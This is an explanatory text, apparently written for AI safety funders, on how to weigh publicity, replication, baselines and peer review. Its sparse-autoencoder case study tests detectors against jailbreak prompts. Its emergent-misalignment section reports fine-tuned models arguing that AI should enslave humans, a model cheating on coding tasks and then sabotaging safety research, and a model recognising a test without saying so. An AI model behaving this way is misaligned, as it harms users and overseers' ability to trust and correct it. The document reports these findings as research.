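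Scientists also respond to newspaper coverage. Phillips and colleagues (1991) compared articles in the New England Journal of Medicine that The New York Times had covered with similar articles that it had not. The covered articles received 72.8% more citations from other scientists in the first year, and they stayed ahead for ten years. A strike in 1978 let Phillips and colleagues check whether the Times had simply picked the best articles. For 12 weeks the Times produced an edition for the record but did not distribute it, so its journalists kept choosing medical articles to cover, but readers never saw the coverage. Articles chosen during the strike received no more citations than similar articles the Times had not chosen. According to a release from UC San Diego, where Phillips worked, this ruled out the idea that the Times merely spots articles that would have done well anyway. The strike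 covered only about a dozen issues of the journal, so the comparison involves few articles, but the difference is hard to explain without the publicity.

Publicity spreads real information. Peress, in *The Media and the Diffusion of Information in Financial Markets*, found that stock trading fell 12% on days when national newspapers were on strike, and concluded that newspapers make markets more efficient by passing on the previous day's news. A funder can reasonably learn of a result from the press, but it is a mistake to count both the result and its coverage as evidence.

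### Do famous findings replicate less often?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used data from three large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the social sciences. Across 80 replications, the papers that failed to replicate had received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, Times Higher Education reported. For papers in Nature and Science the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year, but that compares only eight failures with 13 successes, and a few very famous papers could account for much of it. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* describes the papers that replicated as cited "153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations.

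Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting results. Surprising claims are also less likely to be true to begin with, and more likely to be talked about if published. Findings continue to be cited after they fail to replicate, and only 12% of those later citations acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced later citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

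In a larger study, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a model to predict from a paper's text whether it would replicate, and applied it to more than 14,000 psychology papers. Contrary to the earlier finding, citation counts were unrelated to the predictions, but papers with more media attention were more likely to be predicted to fail. Although these are predictions rather than actual replications, a funder has better grounds to be suspicious of heavy press coverage than of a high citation count.

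Investors who buy what is in the news have had a similar experience. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, by Bendavid, Franzoni and colleagues, found that specialised exchange-traded funds, which tend to hold stocks with high past returns and heavy media exposure, earned less than their risk justified once the excitement faded.

None of these studies shows how large the discount should be for alignment research, because nobody has systematically repeated a large sample of alignment experiments. For now a funder has to learn from individual cases.

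### Sparse autoencoders: the early results

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes text or images. A neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts spreads each concept across many of them.

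A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to untangle this. It approximates each list of activations *x* as a sum of patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant and each *f* measures how strongly a pattern is present. Training reduces the error in the approximation but penalises using many patterns at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given word. Researchers then try to name each pattern, or feature, by looking at the text that activates it.

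In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to a very small, single-layer language model. The SAEs extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. A human rater scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not even guess at its role. The median feature scored 12.

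*Scaling Monosemanticity*, in May 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. Anthropic's researchers extracted up to 34 million features, some of them related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. When they turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day, and The New York Times and other newspapers covered the research. In the paper, the researchers warned against reading too much into a deception feature, because a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

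Other laboratories soon followed. In June 2024 OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, and that summer Google DeepMind released hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls SAEs "the hot topic" of the field for the year and a half before early 2025. No count of the people working on SAEs is available, but Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 full-time staff for all work on reverse-engineering networks, including SAEs.

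One early warning came from Bushnaq (2024), who pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's approximation made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability did not realise this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

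### What happened when researchers added baselines

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting users with harmful intentions even when they disguised a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts given to a Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

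The baseline was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. It is among the simplest tools in machine learning. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that it always ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to discard useful information, since a linear probe applied to their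 approximations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one applied to the original activations.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for telling harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless training prompts included questions. Fixing the flaw probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

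Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had reached similar conclusions a month earlier across a wide range of datasets. SAEs rarely beat the baselines, and did so mainly when many of the labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they worked hard on a baseline. They also noted that few negative results had been published by then, though most existing studies had not compared SAEs with strong alternatives.

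Smith and colleagues did not think their own experiment was decisive, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They gave more weight to the number of teams that had looked for useful applications and found few. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour. DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider move from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems.

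The early papers made claims that later work mostly left standing. Readers added others.

| Claim | Evidence in 2023 and 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand many SAE features | Blind ratings and many examples | Still true, but SAEs can also produce plausible features from untrained networks |
| Changing a feature changes the model's behaviour | The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration | Still true, but simpler methods often steer models better |
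| The features are the concepts the model really uses | Suggestive examples only | Doubtful |
| SAEs will beat simpler tools on safety tasks | Almost none | Mostly negative so far |

The finding about untrained networks is a serious problem for the first claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard methods appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. If a method produces readable explanations of a network that has learned nothing, readability alone is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. On the third claim, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

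### Replies from defenders, and Anthropic's change of priorities

Some defenders of SAEs argue that critics tested them on the wrong task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be a poor way to act on a concept researchers already know, such as harmful intent, but think they are much better at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature fits this view, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that linear probes could also expose such flaws. A team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting attempts to misuse biology, but it came from combining information across a whole prompt, which other kinds of probe can also do.

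SAEs are useful for discovery, and Anthropic's researchers still described them as "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* (2026). But usefulness for discovery is a smaller claim than the one that excited funders and researchers in 2024.

Cammarata, who helped develop the original case for superposition, now questions whether networks need untangling at all. In preliminary audits of a modern language model, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main role. If that holds up, SAEs were built to solve a problem that modern networks mostly don't have. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It should be discounted in the same way, because it is surprising and supported so far mainly by one group.

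On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update is weaker evidence against SAEs than it might appear, because Lindsey attributes the change to new needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and several have misbehaved in ways that someone has to investigate.

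The earlier investment may also have contributed indirectly to useful later work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps the SAE approach of compressing and reconstructing activations, but replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary text. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Kantamneni worked on both this paper and the negative study of SAEs.

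A funder in May 2024 had good reason to support SAE research, but little reason to assume it would soon produce better safety tools. Linear probes were already familiar and took little compute. A grant to compare the two methods on a practical task could have produced the answer DeepMind later reached, months earlier and before so many researchers had committed to SAEs.

### A publicised result that held up

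In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which attracted at least as much attention as the SAE papers. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterward, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, even on subjects unrelated to code.

The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A funder who knew only the 20% figure would have overestimated the effect about threefold. But the paper reported both figures and included a strong control. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, training on the same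 flawed code did not make the model misbehave elsewhere.

Other teams soon found similar effects with different methods. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models from three families on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers. They used an SAE to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the behaviour, the kind of discovery that defenders of SAEs have in mind. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to sabotage safety research without being trained to.

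The size of the effect has replicated less well. In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) repeated the insecure-code training on nine newer open models and found misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before the training. OpenAI's team found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. So narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, but how much depends heavily on the model and the data.

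Emergent misalignment was easier to confirm than the hope that SAEs would be useful, because it was a claim that something can happen, and a few clear examples with good controls are enough to establish that. Showing that a method is useful requires comparing it with the alternatives on many tasks, which the early SAE papers did not attempt. Neither kind of result shows by itself that a research agenda reduces risk.

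### A procedure for the funder

1. **Score the result before reading the coverage.** Someone who has not followed the news should score the paper from its methods and results, and record the score before discussing it. In the running example, A has a 20% weight on its one result, so each point of inflation in the staff's score out of 10 raises A's estimate by 0.04. For B, which has a 50% weight, a point of inflation in the average score adds 0.10.

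2. **Ask what the team would have published if the result had gone the other way.** If the team would have published regardless, and the funder would have counted the result, ordinary shrinkage is enough, even if the press picked the result because it was high. Unpublished attempts need a further discount. Suppose a team tries *k* versions of an experiment, each with its own independent noise, and publishes only the best one, with result *r*. The probability of seeing that result, given a promise of *p*, now includes the chance that all the other versions came out lower:

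   Φ((*r* − *p*) / σ)^(*k* − 1)

   where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. This factor is smaller when *p* is high, so it pulls the estimate down. For A's result of 2.0, the effect is as follows.

   | Versions tried | Agenda A's estimate |
   |---|---|
   | 1 | 1.20 |
   | 3 | 1.16 |
   | 5 | 1.12 |
   | 10 | 1.05 |

   A team may not remember or admit every attempt, so the funder should ask for experiment logs or a plan written in advance.

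3. **Look for a simple baseline.** The score should reflect how much the new method improves on the best cheap alternative. If the paper makes no such comparison, the funder can pay another team to make one before paying for expansion.

4. **Count independent teams that tested the claim that matters.** Several laboratories trained SAEs and found readable features, so a simple count in 2024 would have been reassuring. Hardly any of them had tested whether the features were more useful than a linear probe.

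The funder applies this to its three agendas. A fresh reader also gives A's famous result a 10, and the paper includes a reasonable baseline, but the team says it tried five versions and wrote up the best, so A's estimate falls to 1.12. B's four results come from four separate teams that reported all their experiments, so B stays at 1.20. C still has no usable result and stays at 1.00. B now leads, although it has received little press attention and a quarter as much money from other funders as A.

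## Using expert reviewers and knowing how far they agree

Agenda C still has no usable result, so the invented funder has so far had to judge it only by how past agendas have fared. The funder could also ask experts to score C's research plan. Experts can judge work that nobody has done yet, and most research funders rely on them. But two experts often give the same proposal very different scores, so the funder needs to know how much experts disagree before deciding how much weight to give their scores.

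### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in reviewers' scores that reflects differences between proposals and not between reviewers. To estimate it, a funder has several people score each of many proposals. Suppose four reviewers score every proposal out of 10. Scores for the same proposal have a variance of 4, and the proposals' average scores have a variance of 2. An average of four scores keeps a quarter of the reviewers' noise, which is 4/4 = 1, so real differences between proposals account for the other 1. The reliability of a single reviewer is then

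*r* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

Averaging raises reliability because the reviewers' errors partly cancel. If a single score has a total variance of 1, then *r* of that is real and 1 − *r* is noise. With *k* reviewers the noise falls to (1 − *r*)/*k*, and the reliability of their average is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of several reviewers' scores. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, a funder needs sixteen to reach 0.8, because 16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2/4 = 0.8.

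The formula is also the shrinkage weight from the running example, with reviewers in place of results. In that example, one early result got a weight of 0.2 and the average of four got 0.5, and the formula gives the same weights for one reviewer and four. A funder can therefore shrink a panel's average score towards the prior by the same rule as an average of early results.

Very few funders can find sixteen reviewers for each proposal, but they can choose well with a reliability below 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder backs the highest-scoring proposals, its picks will beat the average proposal by √*R* times the margin that perfect knowledge would achieve, where *R* is the reliability of the panel's average score.

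| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of their average | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 89% |

The first three reviewers provide about two-thirds of the possible gain, and the next thirteen add less than a quarter. This assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If every reviewer overrates a fashionable method, their scores will agree closely and reliability will look high, because the calculation counts a shared mistake as a real difference between proposals.

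### What studies of peer review found

In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) sent new reviewers 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by drawing lots. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on which reviewers happened to be chosen.

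Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. They resampled each panel's scores many times to estimate what a slightly different panel would have decided. Only 9% of proposals were funded every time, 61% were never funded, and 29% were funded some of the time. Of the proposals the funder had supported, 59% were rejected by some of the simulated panels.

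Pier and colleagues (2018) found the least agreement. They ran four mock panels in which 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 real cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated reliability at zero, meaning that two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of them, whereas they would have disagreed on about 35% if both had chosen at random. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted list would have changed if the organisers had run the review again. Beygelzimer and colleagues,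 who analysed the 2021 data, thought decisions would be more arbitrary at a more selective conference.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied to the finding of zero in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*. All 25 of Pier's applications had won NIH funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so reviewers were comparing only strong proposals. Using real scores from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, Erosheva and colleagues showed that estimates of reliability are often zero when the sample contains only the best proposals. When they included the full range of proposals, their estimates rose above 0.6.

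Suppose one reviewer's reliability is 0.4 across all proposals. Quality varies only about 22% as much among the best fifth as across the full set, measured by variance, but reviewers' errors are just as large. Reliability within the best fifth therefore falls to about 0.13.

Erosheva's reply answers the charge that peer review is arbitrary, but it is less reassuring for a funder, because after rejecting the weak proposals, the funder has to choose among those that reviewers can hardly tell apart.

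### Do scores predict what the research achieves?

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so a funder also wants to know whether high-scoring research turns out better. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After allowing for the applicant's record and institution, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents.

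Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top fifth. Within that group, scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. They considered this the relevant range because the success rate for applications had often fallen to about 10%.

The two findings are compatible because better scores go with better research over a wide range of quality, but the link is too weak to rank the leading candidates. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) saw a similar pattern when they followed up the 2014 NeurIPS papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers, most of which had weaker scores, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

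Experts also struggle when they can see only the idea. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave 48 journal editors and editorial board members short pitches from published management papers, with the methods and results removed, and asked them to guess which of four journal tiers had published each paper. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Individual agreement, measured as kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was at most 0.05. Journal tier is a rough measure of quality, so some wrong answers may have been sound judgements.

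### Researchers judging alignment proposals

The best evidence on alignment itself comes from *TASTE* (2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers independently scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

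Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

With discussion alone, agreement fell slightly over all judgements and rose only among those in which the researcher felt strongly confident. That rise, from 59% to 68%, is based on about 60 comparisons after discussion, so the 68% has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. Discussion may still have added something that averaging cannot, since agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues instead averaged the strong-confidence scores with the discussion partner's, though this sample was also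 small.

An agreement rate can be converted into a reliability. If scores follow bell curves, two reviewers whose scores have reliability *r* will prefer the same one of two proposals with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

An agreement of 53% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, so a funder would need 39 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. The sample can't rule out a true reliability of zero, or one as high as 0.25. The task was also hard, because the three proposals answered the same question and researchers had about six minutes for each before the discussion.

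Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models using only the clearest comparisons between proposals. They required strong confidence after discussion and a gap of at least two points between the scores, and they allowed comparisons between proposals for different questions. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree on these 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures describe easy choices, so a funder can't expect its reviewers to agree as often on an ordinary batch of applications.

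Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. Baig and colleagues had the model Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
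| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A funder could cheaply resolve about a third of these disagreements with clearer proposals, a literature search and a second reading. The two largest causes are harder to remove. Researchers who expect different things of future AI systems will value the same experiment differently, however carefully they read about it.

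### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read every application in an afternoon, which would help a funder short of reviewers, but almost all of them performed close to chance on the 92 pairs, with accuracy ranging from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, improving from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer and reaching 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on that.

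The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the models could not discuss the proposals with anyone. But general ability helped little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how much computing power a researcher used to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per run. These tasks had measurable outcomes, which a choice between alignment proposals does not. A funder can leave the choice of problem to people and use a model to help design experiments, for example by asking it to suggest the simple baseline that a proposal should beat.

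Training might improve models' judgement. In the management study, Gong and colleagues trained small models on the journal tiers of several thousand earlier papers, and the best model identified 59.2% of tiers correctly, far more than the editors did. Alignment research has no comparable record to train models on. A model trained on past grants would also learn the funders' preferences, including any mistaken ones.

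Cheap models also affect the supply of applications. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round at Anthropic without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

### Choosing people for the MATS fellowship

Some funders choose researchers before they choose projects, and have since learned how those researchers did. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, places about 120 people with about 100 mentors each round. An analysis of selection at MATS (2026) uses the programme's internal records from five rounds. It is unsigned, so it may not represent the fellowship's official view.

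MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether information in the applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave. Application features explained 8% of the variance in ratings in one round, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. The write-up summarises this as less than 25%, which does not fit the last two figures. Those figures are probably too high, though, because the later rounds had fewer than 70 fellows each and at least seven features. With so few fellows per feature, even random features would appear to explain a tenth or more of the variance. "About a quarter at most" is therefore a fair summary.

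Applicants who scored well on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, were much more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. The narrow range that Erosheva and colleagues describe may be part of the explanation. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and most of them had done well on the test, so we can't tell from the data how applicants with poor scores would have fared. The ratings are also a crude measure, because mentors' ratings of four separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed a single overall impression.

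Mentors wanted different things. In the summer 2026 round, AI models scored the applicants on a central rubric, and each mentor or team then ranked its own candidates. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares these rankings with the central score for 25 teams. The correlation ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. Teams ranked as few as five people each, and a correlation of −0.60 can easily arise by chance in a group that small. But some of the differences depended on the research area. Interpretability mentors gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skill, while mentors in control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills.

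The unsigned analysis concludes that selectors can hope to identify the people unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking near the top is largely guesswork. (What an applicant's past work adds to this is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Two funding rounds in numbers

The UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an assessment of relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability reduced these to 101. Staff helped the remaining applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals in depth, and 60 won funding.

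About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, and three in five of the rest got a grant, so most of the selection happened before the in-depth review. That is sensible if reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, but it means a good proposal was most likely to be rejected at the stage where it got the least attention. A funder could check for this by sending a random sample of early rejections, perhaps 30 or 40, through the full review.

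grantmaking.ai, a public platform for AI safety donations, ran a smaller and faster round in July 2026. Manifund, which handled the payments, lists three reviewers and a budget of $1 million, for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. At those sizes the budget could cover anywhere from 20 to 200 grants. If 300 people applied and each reviewer spent ten minutes on every application, the reading alone would take each of them 50 hours. The timetable allowed 15 days between the priority deadline and the final decisions.

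Most application details were public and anyone could comment. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which is an inexpensive way to get more opinions. But later commenters could read earlier comments, which made their opinions less independent.

### How to run a review

Reviewers should record their scores before they see anyone else's. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes independent errors, and a reviewer who has read a colleague's enthusiastic comment adds less new information. grantmaking.ai's organisers considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. Hiding scores until everyone has submitted theirs takes almost no effort, and it also gives the funder the data to calculate how reliable its own reviewers' scores are.

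Discussion should come afterwards. In an earlier study of mock NIH panels, Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussion brought the members of a panel closer together but drove different panels further apart. A funder who looks only at its own panel may therefore mistake growing agreement for growing accuracy. Discussion is most useful for catching misread proposals and missing references, so reviewers could discuss only proposals on which their scores differ widely.

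Confidence ratings take seconds to collect, and the TASTE results suggest they are informative after a discussion. But researchers felt strongly confident in fewer than one in five of those comparisons, so a funder can't discard the rest. It can give confident scores more weight and send the uncertain proposals to another reviewer who knows the subject better.

Rubrics are more contentious. Some people in AI policy complain that the largest AI safety funders judge applications informally, without written criteria or points, so neither applicants nor funders can tell whether decisions follow the funders' stated goals. These critics want funders to write down their criteria and explain any exceptions, rather than follow the point totals mechanically.

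This complaint applies to some funders more than others. UK AISI published the five criteria for its first stage. Bergal (2023) explains in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund gave applications numerical ratings and had a minimum score for funding. The fund raised that minimum when money became scarcer in late 2022, and Bergal could estimate that the new minimum would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. But applicants cannot learn from a numerical rating what earns points, so the ratings address only part of the complaint.

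Rubrics also improve agreement less than their supporters may expect. The TASTE researchers had a detailed rubric and still agreed only 53% of the time at first. Fixed weights would have settled some of their disagreements by imposing the funder's view of how much novelty matters compared with importance. The CodeSignal scores show that a criterion can be precise and easy to apply without predicting anything useful. The stronger reason to use a rubric is that it leaves a record, so the funder can later see which criteria predicted success and drop the others.

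### Drawing lots among near-ties

Some proposals will remain too close to separate, however well a funder runs its review. Suppose three reviewers score each proposal out of 10, and a single score has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the running example. The difference between two proposals' averages then has a standard error of 3 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the higher-scoring proposal is better.

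Some funders draw lots when reviewers' scores don't clearly separate proposals. Heyard and colleagues (2022) describe how the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model of reviewers' scores to estimate each proposal's rank and the uncertainty around it. The foundation funds proposals clearly above the funding line, rejects those clearly below it, and can choose at random among those the model can't place on either side.

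The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A panel first removes proposals that do not qualify. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants and found 63% in favour of the lottery for these grants and 25% against. Only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. Most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications, despite hopes that lotteries would save applicants time. The British Academy reported a more diverse group of grant holders after it began drawing lots among good applications for small grants, but it had no control group to show that the lottery was the cause.

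These results cover applicants' opinions and who receives the money, not whether lotteries lead to better research. In theory, a lottery does slightly worse than following unbiased scores. With three reviewers and a reliability of 0.43, a proposal that leads by one point is on average 0.43 points better, and tossing a coin between the two gives up half of that advantage. A funder may gladly accept this small loss to shorten meetings or to stop reviewers' tastes from deciding every close call.

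A lottery also produces unusually good data on what grants achieve, because winners and losers differ only by luck. A funder can follow both groups for two years and compare their results. This may be the best reason for alignment funders to try a lottery, since they have few other ways to measure their effect.

### Comparing whole agendas

The studies of peer review mostly compare proposals within one field, which helps a funder decide which teams within agenda B to support. Comparing B with A is harder, because the people who know most about an agenda usually work on it. They chose that work partly because they believe in it, and a large grant to a rival agenda may mean less money for them.

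TASTE gives little guidance here. Its proposals were based on research in control, scalable oversight and deliberately misaligned test models, and the model that wrote them was told to exclude most interpretability work. The disagreements over expectations and weights would probably be larger between, say, an alignment theorist and an interpretability researcher, who disagree about what kind of evidence counts.

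Studies from other fields disagree about whether reviewers favour work close to their own. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers did favour such applications but were also better at telling which of them were good, and that this knowledge improved decisions slightly more than the bias harmed them. In an experiment with medical research proposals at a university, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own subject. A funder therefore can't apply a standard correction, and needs to measure the bias among its own reviewers by asking each of them to score several agendas.

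The make-up of a panel can decide the outcome. Suppose the invented funder recruits six reviewers for agendas A, B and C. A is the largest field, so four come from A, one from B and one from C. Each reviewer scores their own agenda 8 out of 10 and the others 5.

| | Average of all six reviewers | Average without each agenda's own researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Agenda B | 5.5 | 5.0 |
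| Agenda C | 5.5 | 5.0 |

A's lead of 1.5 points comes entirely from the number of its researchers on the panel. A panel of sixty in the same proportions would produce the same lead. More researchers train in a well-funded agenda and then make up more of the reviewers, so the bias can reinforce itself.

Leaving out the insiders removes their bias but also loses what only they know. It is better to have B's researchers rank the teams within B, where their loyalty to the agenda matters less. For comparisons between agendas, the funder can ask everyone for the same dated, checkable forecasts it asks of its own staff. An insider who is too optimistic will eventually score poorly. Some funders also ask evaluators how the value of each extra dollar falls as a grant gets larger, which matters when splitting a budget.

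In the running example, the funder uses only the outsiders' scores. It does not add them to its estimates for A and B, because the outsiders had read the same published results that the staff scored, so adding their scores would count that evidence twice. C had no results to read, and the five outsiders gave its plan an average of 5, the same as past agendas. The estimates therefore stay at 1.12 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.00 for C.

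## Using the track records of researchers and teams

Agenda C has no usable results, but the people who want to work on it have usually published before. If that work was good, a funder might expect their next project to be good too. The reliability of that expectation depends on persistence, the degree to which past performance predicts later performance.

Success in science is heavily concentrated. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021 and found that the most productive tenth dominated the leading journals in every period and discipline. This doesn't show that the same people stayed in the top tenth. Part of the pattern also comes from the study's productivity measure, which gives extra credit for publishing in prestigious journals.

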